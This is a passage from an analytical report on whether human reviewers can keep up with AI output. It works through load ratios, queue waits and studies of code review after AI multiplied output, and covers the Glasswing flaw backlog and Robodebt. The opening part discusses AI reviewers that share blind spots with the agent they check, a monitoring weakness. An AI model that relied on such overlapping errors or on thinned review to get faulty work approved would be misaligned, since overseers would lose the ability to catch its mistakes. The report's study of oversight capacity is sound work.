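Shared errors are a particular danger when the reviewer and the agent run on the same model. If the agent misreads a policy rule about payments in instalments, a second copy of the model may misread it in the same way and approve the change. Clinton writes that Anthropic's narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no data. Separate instructions probably reduce the overlap without removing it. Testing the reviewer with invented faults won't reveal this problem, because they are not the mistakes the model makes. The insurer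 should therefore include in the test real faults by its agent that people discovered later.

Clinton says that Anthropic's present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This test is useful because those bugs got past whatever checks existed at the time. But the reviewers can draw on records of past incidents, so they may do worse on bugs they have no record of.

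False alarms matter too, because a reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging every change. If the insurer's software wrongly flags one change in ten, it raises 160 false alarms in December. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 27 of the engineers' 400 hours.

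## Calculating load against review capacity

In December the insurer's changes needed 800 hours of review, and its engineers had 400 available. *Review load* is the number of hours people would need to check a period's AI output properly. Dividing it by review capacity gives the *load ratio*, which was 2 for the insurer.

The insurer's sum is easy because its engineers review every change. A company whose agents take thousands of small actions will often send only some of them to a person. Take a hypothetical online retailer whose agent decides refund claims. The agent makes 1,200 decisions a day, and the retailer's rules hold back 15% of them, the largest refunds, for a person to approve. A proper check takes eight minutes on average, and five reviewers each have five hours a day for it. The general formula is

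$$\text{load ratio} = \frac{\text{actions per day} \times \text{share sent to review} \times \text{minutes each needs}}{\text{reviewers} \times \text{review hours each} \times 60}$$

and for the retailer it gives

$$\frac{1{,}200 \times 0.15 \times 8}{5 \times 5 \times 60} = \frac{1{,}440}{1{,}500} = 0.96$$

or 24 hours of work for 25 hours of capacity. The ratio would reach 1 at 1,250 decisions a day.

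### What each term should count

The actions are the consequential ones, here refund decisions, and not every database lookup along the way. They have to cover the same period as the reviewers' hours. If the agent works seven days a week and the reviewers work five, each week brings 168 hours of review load for 125 hours of capacity, and the true ratio is 1.34. (The figures below assume that both work the same days.)

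The share sent to review covers every refund that the retailer's rules require a person to check, including any that reviewers skip. The minutes are the time a competent reviewer needs, taken from a timed sample like the insurer's.

Correcting past mistakes also uses up review capacity. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in office work, Bartolucci and Vivo stress that errors reviewers miss often return to the same team as corrections and complaints. If three refunds a day go wrong and each takes reviewers an hour to sort out, the retailer's capacity falls to 22 hours and its ratio rises to 1.09.

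Like the insurer, the retailer may have too few specialists, and a single ratio would hide the shortage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. Suppose that 30 of the retailer's 180 daily reviews are disputes over expensive goods, which take 24 minutes each and which only two of the five reviewers are qualified to decide. Those two have 12 hours of work and 10 hours of capacity, a ratio of 1.2. The other three also have 12 hours of work but 15 hours of capacity, a ratio of 0.8, so the overall ratio is still 0.96.

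### When the agent takes on a quarter more work

If the number of decisions rises by 25%, to 1,500 a day, then 225 refunds need review. Reviewing them takes 30 hours, and the ratio is 1.2.

If the reviewers go on taking eight minutes over each refund, they leave five hours of work undone every day. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that use AI, writes such a backlog as a running total. If $B_t$ is the backlog on day $t$, $A_t$ the new work and $R$ the capacity, then

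$$B_{t+1} = \max(0,\ B_t + A_t - R)$$

After 20 working days the retailer's backlog is 100 hours. That is four days' work for the whole team, so a refund that joins the end of the queue waits four days.

The reviewers may instead clear the queue every evening, which leaves 6.7 minutes per refund. Suppose that 4% of refunds contain a mistake, and that reviewers with eight minutes find 70% of the mistakes. Before the increase, they found five a day and missed about two. Russell's code inspectors found roughly six errors an hour at any reading speed. If refund reviewers also find mistakes at a constant hourly rate, they will still find five a day after the increase but miss four of the nine, and a manager who tracks the number of mistakes caught will see no change.

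Time pressure may also make reviewers more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

The formula must therefore use the minutes a review requires, not the minutes reviewers actually spend. With the 6.7 minutes the retailer's reviewers spend, the ratio after the increase is exactly 1. If the ratio is calculated from time spent, a team that always finishes its queue by the evening can never exceed 1, however fast it reads.

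### Queues form before the ratio reaches 1

At 0.96 the retailer has one spare hour a day. If a reviewer is ill for a day, capacity falls to 20 hours, leaving four hours of work that take the team four days to clear. If the illness lasts a week, clearing the backlog takes four weeks. The team can't use quiet days to get ahead, because nobody can review a refund that the agent hasn't decided yet. The backlog formula includes the zero so that unused hours don't carry over the way unfinished work does.

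Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate the average wait for review. In the simplest model, a single reviewer takes items in order of arrival, items arrive at random, and review times vary widely around their average. If the load ratio is $r$, the average wait before a review starts is $r/(1-r)$ times the average review time. The table also shows the wait when five reviewers share one queue, calculated with a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges in 1917.

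| Load ratio | Wait with one reviewer, in reviews | The same in minutes | Wait with five reviewers, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 72 | 12 |
| 0.96 | 24 | 192 | 36 |

Waits are much shorter with five reviewers because a refund waits only when all five are busy, and one of them is soon free. The retailer gets this benefit only if the next free reviewer takes the oldest refund. If it assigns each refund to a reviewer on arrival, it has five one-person queues, and the average wait at a load of 0.96 is more than three hours instead of 36 minutes. Even in a shared queue, the average wait is eight times as long at 0.96 as at 0.80.

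Uneven work lengthens the wait further. Bartolucci and Vivo use a version of the one-reviewer formula that allows for this:

$$\text{wait} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times \text{average review time}$$

Here $c^2$ is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average, and it equals 1 in the simplest model. If nine refunds in ten take four minutes to review and the tenth takes 44, the average is still eight minutes, but $c^2$ is 2.25 and the wait is 1.6 times as long as in the simplest model.

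In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51 but leaves a few tasks that need long repairs. Tasks then wait longer than they did when people did everything by hand, unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but the effect requires only a modest average saving and a few very slow cases.

Uneven arrivals have a similar effect. In an extreme case, the retailer's agent delivers all 180 refunds at nine in the morning. Even if every review takes exactly eight minutes, each reviewer has 36 to work through, and the average refund waits 140 minutes. The retailer could shorten that wait at no cost by running the agent steadily through the day.

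The waits in the table are long-run averages. When load stays at 0.96 of capacity, waits take weeks to reach those averages, or months with a single reviewer. A company that tracks only the age of its queue will therefore notice a shortage later than one that calculates the ratio of load to capacity.

A queue can also change how people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each extra minute on one item delays everything behind it, so a rational reviewer who is neither tired nor careless will still skip items whose risk of error is below some threshold. The threshold rises as the queue grows. In one of their calculations, riskier work lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from 11% to 33%, so reviewers would pass an item with a 25% chance of error without looking at it. The model assumes that delay is harmful, so a retailer can remove some of the pressure by telling its reviewers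 that refunds can wait until tomorrow.

### Reviewing less lowers the ratio

The easiest way to lower the load ratio is to send less work to review. If the retailer cuts the reviewed share from 15% to 10%, its reviewers have 120 refunds a day, or 16 hours of work, and the ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.64. But the number of refunds that go out unreviewed rises from 1,020 to 1,080 a day, and neither the agent nor the reviewers have improved.

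Even that comparison understates the change. Suppose the retailer cut reviews by raising the review threshold from £100 to £200. The 60 refunds it no longer reviews average £140, while the 1,020 it never reviewed average £25. The number of unreviewed refunds then rises by only 6%, but their total value rises by a third.

| | Reviewing 15% | Reviewing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Load ratio | 0.96 | 0.64 |
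| Human review coverage | 15% | 10% |
| Refunds unreviewed per day | 1,020 | 1,080 |
| Value unreviewed per day | £25,500 | £33,900 |
| Largest refund that needs no review | £100 | £200 |

The retailer should report all five lines together. Without coverage and the severity of what goes unreviewed, a manager can't distinguish a team that has caught up from one that has stopped reviewing some refunds. The ratio of 0.64 may be too low, because smaller refunds are probably simpler. If the 60 needed only five minutes each, the remaining 120 need 9.5 minutes each, and the ratio is 0.76. It also helps to keep calculating the ratio under the old rule for a few months, so that managers don't mistake the rule change for a change in workload.

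Reviewing less can still be the right decision. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that looks for the least human review time that doesn't lead to more incidents or more changes that engineers have to undo. The team began doing this only once it had high coverage and thorough reviews. Both measures are lagging indicators, but the retailer can find out sooner whether it is reviewing too little by having people check a random sample of the refunds its rules let through.

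### How much warning the ratio gives

If review load grows by a fraction $g$ each month and capacity stays the same, a company can calculate when the ratio will reach 1. After $t$ months a ratio of $r$ has become $r(1+g)^t$, so

$$r(1+g)^t = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

This is the warning time. From 0.6, with growth of 10% a month, it is about 5.4 months.

| Load ratio now | Months left at 5% monthly growth | At 10% | At 20% |
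|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.80 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The number of changes merged at Anthropic rose seven- to twelvefold over about four months, which is compound growth of 63% to 86% a month. If a company's review load grew at these rates while its capacity stayed fixed, its ratio of load to capacity would rise from 0.6 to 1 in 25 to 32 days. This calculation doesn't show that Anthropic's own ratio rose this fast, because automated reviewers do much of the checking there and each change may now take more or less work to review.

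Load grows with both the number of decisions and the time each review takes. If the retailer's decisions increase by 6% a month and the minutes each review needs by 4%, load grows by $1.06 \times 1.04 - 1$, or about 10% a month. Starting from a load of 0.6, that leaves just over five months of warning, while counting only decisions would suggest almost nine.

Errors in the ratio also make the warning time uncertain. The insurer's timed sample put the average review at between 26 and 34 minutes. With the same relative uncertainty, a measured ratio of 0.6 could be anywhere between 0.52 and 0.68, and the warning time at 10% growth could be between four and seven months. A company that wants to act before queues lengthen needs a limit below 1, which shortens the warning. At the same growth rate, the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in only three months.

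Naito derives the same formula, with years in place of months, and uses it to show why hiring adds so little time. Multiplying capacity by $k$ extends the warning by only $\ln k/\ln(1+g)$. With load growing by 10% a month, a sixth reviewer would give the retailer 1.9 more months, and a seventh would add another 1.6. Doubling the team to ten would add about seven months in total. Halving the growth rate, by contrast, would roughly double the remaining time. Hiring adds much more time only if capacity grows by some percentage $h$ every month, which changes the denominator to $\ln(1+g)-\ln(1+h)$, and a company is unlikely to train reviewers at that pace for long.

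Naito writes about patent offices, courts and journals, which must accept submissions from anyone. He treats his capacity condition as an untested hypothesis and excludes organisations that control how much work arrives. The retailer is such an organisation. Unlike a patent office, it can limit its agent to 1,250 decisions a day until it has more reviewers, though it would then have to leave some claims to its human staff or make customers wait.

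### Counting agents per person

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), based partly on a survey of 31,000 workers, proposes that companies track a simpler measure, the "human-agent ratio". It says managers should ask how many agents each role needs and how many people it takes to guide them. According to the report, a company wastes potential if it has too few agents per person and overwhelms people's capacity for judgement if it has too many. The report gives no formula or recommended number, but says the right balance differs from task to task.

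The human-agent ratio counts agents per person and ignores how much work each agent does. Suppose the retailer runs 20 copies of its refund agent, or four per reviewer. If the copies take on 25% more work, the load ratio rises from 0.96 to 1.2, but there are still four copies per reviewer. If an engineer merges the 20 copies into one faster agent, the human-agent ratio falls to a fifth of an agent per person and the reviewers' work stays the same. The human-agent ratio is useful for planning who is responsible for which agent, but it doesn't show whether those people have time to check the agents' work.

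### A backlog of flaws found by AI

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find security flaws in important software. It publishes a ledger of the results for open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, the programmers who look after each project.

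The figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a company that sells data on security flaws. The 217 is too low as a count of repairs, since Anthropic (2026) lists 629 flaws as patched by maintainers on its public dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the 217 are those of the 629 that the ledger lists as fixed. Even on Anthropic's count, more than 4,400 of the 5,087 reported flaws had no patch.

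Most of the backlog is at an earlier stage, where outside security firms review the candidate flaws that Anthropic's models find. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidates and the firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". A month earlier, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave the totals as over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. The models therefore produced roughly 9,000 candidates that month while reviewers finished a few hundred. If every candidate needed a review, the month's load ratio, measured in flaws instead of hours, was around 20. At the average pace of the preceding half year, about 1,000 reviews a month, the firms would need more than two and a half years to clear the remaining candidates, even if the models found nothing new.

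Counting items somewhat overstates the work, because by November 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, nearly a quarter, were marked as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as repeats of the company's own findings, so delay doesn't explain them, though VulnCheck may be right that flaws left for a long time get found by someone else. Software that recognised the duplicates would shorten the queue even if reviewers worked at the same speed.

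In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a quicker way to receive reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) sets out the terms of this opt-in service, which sends projects reports that no human has reviewed. Anthropic aims it at projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service reduces Anthropic's load, much as reviewing fewer refunds reduced the retailer's, except that here the maintainers have to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers would have done.

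The amount of work depends on how many reports are wrong. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, though this counts flaws that maintainers already knew about or chose not to fix. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received a batch of 34 reports from Anthropic and, according to VulnCheck, rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had nine still to assess. One project is not enough to judge the service, but the minutes in the load formula have to include time spent on false alarms.

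Cornelißen runs a much smaller search, in which people verify every flaw before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The two searches are hard to compare because his has produced so few reports, but he attributes the fix rate to the checking, which also limits how many flaws he can report. An organisation whose agents produce work for others to check should therefore calculate a load ratio for each group of people the work passes through, including those it doesn't employ.

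## What happened to code review when AI multiplied the output

Software companies are a good place to check whether overloaded review leads to harm, because their systems record every change, who approved it and what the reviewer wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so logs of what reviewers did are better evidence.

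### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

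Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using it in different months. Suppose one developer starts in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same period, other developers whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect of AI is the ratio $1.30/1.10$, an increase of about 18%. A statistical model makes this comparison for every starting date at once. It removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as the target.

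By this method, a developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use typical by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and few still worked without AI by 2026. Two stricter versions of the comparison gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of extra pull requests mattered more to reviewers than their cause.

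The findings on review have no comparison group because automated reviewers began checking everyone's pull requests at about the same time, whether or not the author used AI. He et al. can therefore describe how review changed across the company, but not how much of the change came from AI-written code.

### Where the extra review went

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times because the number of active developers rose by about half and each produced twice as many. The number of reviewers also rose by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

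The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement.

These percentages look different once the growth in volume is included. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to the same months, they break down as follows:

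| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the increase roughly matched the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Almost all the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

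The pull requests also got bigger. The median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61. If lines stand for effort, the load per reviewer rose by

$$2.0 \times \frac{61}{35} \approx 3.5$$

This figure is very rough. The mean size of a pull request, which is what matters for total work, rose much less, from about 247 lines to 288. Both means leave out the extremes of the largest pull requests. Using the mean, the load per reviewer rose 2.3 times. Lines are also a poor guide to effort, and the number of files per pull request did not change. But the mix shifted towards new features and bug fixes, which may take longer to review than routine changes.

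Nobody recorded how many hours the reviewers had or needed, so the company's load ratio is unknown. If it was 0.6 in early 2025 and each reviewer's hours stayed the same, it would have reached 1.2 based on the number of pull requests, 1.4 based on mean size and 2.1 based on median size. All three are above 1, but they would call for very different responses.

In 2025 the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests came to take at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests got a written human comment. Among those that did, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at its peak and still about 73 in 2026. The retailer's load ratio also fell because it stopped reviewing some of its refunds.

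### Reverts did not get more common

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. If thinner review let more faults through, engineers should have had to undo or repair more of their changes.

He and colleagues also checked how often developers had to repair their own recent work. Within a week of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Developers were busier after AI-written changes, and bug fixes did not make up a noticeably larger share of their work.

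Volume tripled and the share of reverts fell only slightly, so the company probably had between two and three times as many reverts a month as before. Each one may have been harmless, but somebody had to notice the problem and respond.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The additional fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, or developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. AI also writes more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to identify and may account for some of the increase. The data can't separate these explanations.

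He and colleagues interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They point out that the company may attach its AI label to safer changes, that rising volume can lower the share of changes that are reverted, and that their measures miss incidents, many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable as a setting because it had generous budgets and many new repositories.

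### Why review could thin without visible damage

Automated review may have been good enough. The company's 89% coverage overstates how much careful human review it had to lose, since more than half of its pull requests in early 2025 already got a silent approval or no human review. The software then reviewed many changes that people had barely looked at. Better tests and release procedures can also compensate for thinner review. Spotify changed its testing and its ability to undo releases as AI helped more than double its monthly merged changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

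Harm may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. Output rose steeply in early 2026 and the data end in April, so the code from the busiest months had only weeks to fail. Some faults need an unusual event to trigger them. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a bug that Microsoft released in July 2026 in servers that handle traffic for Microsoft 365. The faulty code ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage in November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but any code can contain a fault that takes months to appear. The study's check for follow-up fixes looked only 7 and 14 days ahead, so it would have missed this bug.

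A third possibility is that the damage occurred in time but the measures of reverts and quick fixes missed it. Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and the person who repairs it may not be the original author. He et al. did not have the company's issue tracker or release records, so they could not count incidents or customer-reported bugs.

### Incident counts at other companies

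In *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work and managing AI spending, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The report uses about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to 3.4 times the rate in the low-use quarters. Merges without human or automated review rose by 31.3%.

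The design is weaker than that of He and colleagues because it has no comparison group. Teams mostly used AI least at the start and most at the end, so the difference also reflects anything else that changed over those two years. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) notes that Faros also has a commercial interest in how people see the problem. That is a reason to check the numbers against one another, though it doesn't make them wrong.

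The headline figure fits poorly with the rest of the report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%. If teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull request should have risen by only

$$\frac{1.579}{1.162} - 1 \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. Different companies may have supplied the different figures, since Faros reports any measure for which it has data from at least six companies. Averaging could also explain the gap. Suppose nine teams see no change, and a tenth goes from one incident per 1,000 pull requests to 25. The average of the ten percentage changes is 240%, even though nine teams are no worse off. Faros does not explain how it combined the results of its teams.

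Faros also did not adjust for pull request size, though it plans to examine this. The average pull request grew by 51.3%. Combined with the 16.2% rise in merges, that means about 76% more changed lines per developer, so incidents per line would have fallen by about 10%. This estimate is as rough as the last one, but it shows how much the result depends on what incidents are divided by.

Later in the year, Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) covered a more recent twelve months. Incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%, but monthly incidents rose by 125.4% and merges without any review by 76.3%. Faros takes the smaller rise per pull request as a sign that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. But if the new baseline already included the earlier deterioration, a 14.5% rise means quality is still getting worse, only more slowly.

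*30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, reports that the company's merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Incidents rose from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026. That was 1.7 times as many incidents with 2.5 times the output, so each change seemed to have become safer. In the second quarter, incidents rose to 53, although output was roughly flat after allowing for a few unusual weeks.

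If the underlying incident rate had been the same in both quarters, a split as uneven as 32 and 53 would occur only about 3% of the time. The jump is consistent with first-quarter changes taking months to cause trouble, although Honeycomb doesn't trace its incidents to particular changes. Over the half year, incidents were 2.3 times their old level, close to the growth in output. Honeycomb concludes that incidents rise roughly in proportion to the number of changes. It also reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, which it credits to safeguards that limit the damage from any one fault.

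The next table puts the results side by side. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the others.

| Source | Number of changes | Failures per change | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (reverts) | 3.1 times | Slightly lower | Two to three times* |
| Faros, first report (incidents) | 1.2 times per developer | 3.4 times reported, 1.4 times implied* | 1.6 times |
| Faros, later results (incidents) | 2.0 times* | 1.1 times | 2.3 times |
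| Honeycomb, first half of 2026 (incidents) | 2.5 times | 0.9 times* | 2.3 times |

Apart from Faros's first headline figure, the results are fairly consistent. Failures per change moved by at most about a third, and total failures rose everywhere. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, likewise links higher AI adoption to more output and less stable delivery.

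The Honeycomb case also suggests that automated approval isn't the only reason incidents increase. Honeycomb does not let software approve changes by itself, but its total number of incidents still grew with its output. Human approval may have kept the incident rate from rising.

### What reviewers say about the load

Logs can't show whether someone who approved a change without comment had read it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers about their work, interviewing 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysing 2,590 survey responses collected there in July and August 2026. Each question went to only some of the respondents.

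Of the respondents, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-written code arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Sixty percent said pull requests were too large more often than before, and 13% said less often. Reviewers fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often according to 47%, and less often according to 19%. These answers make it more likely that some of the extra silent approvals at He and colleagues' company reflected hurried reading, although the two studies may not describe similar workplaces.

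Reviewers also changed what they looked for, with 71% saying they now concentrated more on higher-level questions, such as a change's design and purpose. This could be sensible if software reliably finds the smaller faults, but 54% of respondents to another question said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. In one interview, a developer described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

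Still, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI for help. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and because all the results are self-reported, they can't show whether more faults got through.

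### Did review coverage matter before AI?

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, published by McIntosh and three colleagues in 2014, examined two of the measures that later fell at He and colleagues' company. Coverage was the share of changes that somebody reviewed, and participation was how much reviewers engaged with them, for example by discussing them. The study compared parts within each of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK, allowing for differences such as size and complexity. It estimated that a part with low coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and a part with low participation up to five.

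That result has not held up well. If it did hold, and applied to AI-written code, the growth in silent approvals would be at least as worrying as the fall in coverage. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, the 2020 study that also supplied IBM's detection rate, reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed a great deal depending on which other factors the model included. Models that left out review explained defects as well or better. Past defects, the size of a component and who had written it were more closely related to later defects than review was.

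Research from before AI gives no dependable figure for how many more defects a company should expect when review coverage falls from 89% to 68%. Review may still be useful, but its effect is hard to isolate in ordinary records because teams may review troublesome code differently.

### What would settle the question

The company that He and colleagues studied could test whether automated review is good enough without waiting for anything to go wrong. It could give experienced engineers a random sample of the changes that software alone is about to approve, with no time limit for reviewing them. Any serious fault they find is one that automated review missed. If they find none in 300 changes, the rate of serious faults that they can detect is probably below 1 in 100, by the same $3/n$ rule that applied to the insurer's year without incidents. At half an hour per change, the test would take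 150 hours.

The company could find out whether harm is just delayed by tracing each new incident back to the change that introduced the fault, and recording when that change merged and who or what reviewed it. If changes from early 2026 cause incidents at a higher rate than older changes did at the same age, the flat revert rate was falsely reassuring. This takes a year or more but little extra work, since a careful postmortem identifies the faulty change anyway.

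The company can check even more easily whether reverts and quick fixes are poor measures by comparing them with its incident records and customer complaints for the same months. If complaints per change rose while reverts stayed flat, reverts were a poor measure.

None of these checks fully isolates the effect of human review, because people and software may review different kinds of changes. For that, a company would have to choose at random which changes get a careful human review in addition to the automated one. Suppose 1% of changes cause an incident with human review and 1.5% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

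$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.015 \times 0.985)}{(0.015-0.01)^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

changes. He and colleagues' company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the whole study, so it could collect enough in a little over two months and then wait for incidents. The insurer would need almost ten months at its December pace, and careful review of half the changes would take nearly all of its engineers' 400 hours a month. It would do better to count the faults that get past its reviewers, which are more common than incidents.

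An experiment at one company would not show whether others would get the same result. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a dataset on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, which the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton use to study AI in software production. The data run from January 2021 to August 2026 and cover GitHub activity, work tickets and the AI coding tools each firm adopted. If researchers could link records on that scale to later incidents, they could test whether the firms whose reviewers fell furthest behind later had more failures per change.

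## Testing the ratios against past failures

Until somebody links review records at hundreds of firms to later incidents, the main way to test an indicator is a *backward test*. The tester takes a failure that investigators have already reconstructed and checks whether the indicator would have moved early enough to help. This is easy to do badly, because anyone who knows the outcome can find some number that rose beforehand.

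### How to run a backward test

Before looking at outcomes, the tester writes down the indicator, its limit, what counts as a failure and how soon after a warning the failure must happen. For example, the warning might be a load ratio that doubles within a year, and a failure might count only if it happens in the following year. Without a time window, an indicator that stayed above its limit for a decade would count as having predicted every failure in that decade.

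The tester then calculates the indicator for each month, using only figures that existed in that month and excluding any that investigators worked out afterwards. If the indicator needs a figure that nobody collected, the tester records it as not measurable. Otherwise the tester notes when the indicator passed its limit and when the harm occurred.

The same work has to cover deployments that did not fail. Suppose a tester has records of 40 deployments, ten of which failed:

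| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator passed its limit | 8 | 12 |
| Indicator stayed below its limit | 2 | 18 |

Of the 20 deployments where the indicator was above its limit, 40% failed, compared with 10% of the others, so the indicator seems useful. If it had also been above the limit in 24 of the 30 healthy deployments, it would be worthless, because it would be above the limit 80% of the time whether or not a deployment failed. Someone who studied only the failures would find it above the limit in eight out of ten in both cases.

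A reasonable indicator for the cases that follow is the load ratio, calculated under the review rules that applied at the start, with a doubling within a year as the limit. Using the original rules matters because an organisation can lower its ratio by reviewing less, as the retailer did. All the failures are well known, so nobody can choose this indicator without knowing the outcomes.

### Robodebt

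In 2015 Australia's government began using software to recover overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The tax office had records of people's annual earnings, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. Unless a person supplied payslips, the software could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as their income for every fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would seem to have earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming, and the software would calculate a debt they did not owe.

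The government had compared tax and welfare records for years, but compliance officers used to review discrepancies manually. They checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. After the online system started in September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain a discrepancy. Each letter opened a case of the kind an officer used to review, but not all of them led to debts, so the weekly figure is not a count of debt notices.

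Twenty thousand letters a week is 1.04 million a year, or 52 times the old yearly number of reviews. If the officers had barely been keeping up, the load ratio under the old rules would have risen from 1 to 52. Under the new rules it would have dropped close to zero, because the software no longer sent most cases to an officer.

Officials could have calculated this more than a year before the online system opened. The scheme was a 2015 budget measure and started as a pilot that year, according to the summary in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But the result would not have surprised them, since the scheme saved money by doing without the officers' work.

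They had also heard more serious warnings. The commission's report found that people knew from the beginning that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law, as Schneider (2023), in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, explains. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence that officials ignored advice about its legality. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in late 2019, and the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and says ministers dismissed or ignored concerns for almost five years. (That statement comes from the political opponents of the government that ran the scheme, but the commission was independent.)

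The rise in the ratio helps to explain the scale of the failure, but it did not make the scheme unlawful. The failure happened because of the decision to go ahead despite the legal advice. Officers who obtained payslips could have corrected many of the false debts, so removing that check allowed a bad calculation to reach hundreds of thousands of people. But even ten times as many officers would have approved the same debts if they had all been told to accept the averaged income.

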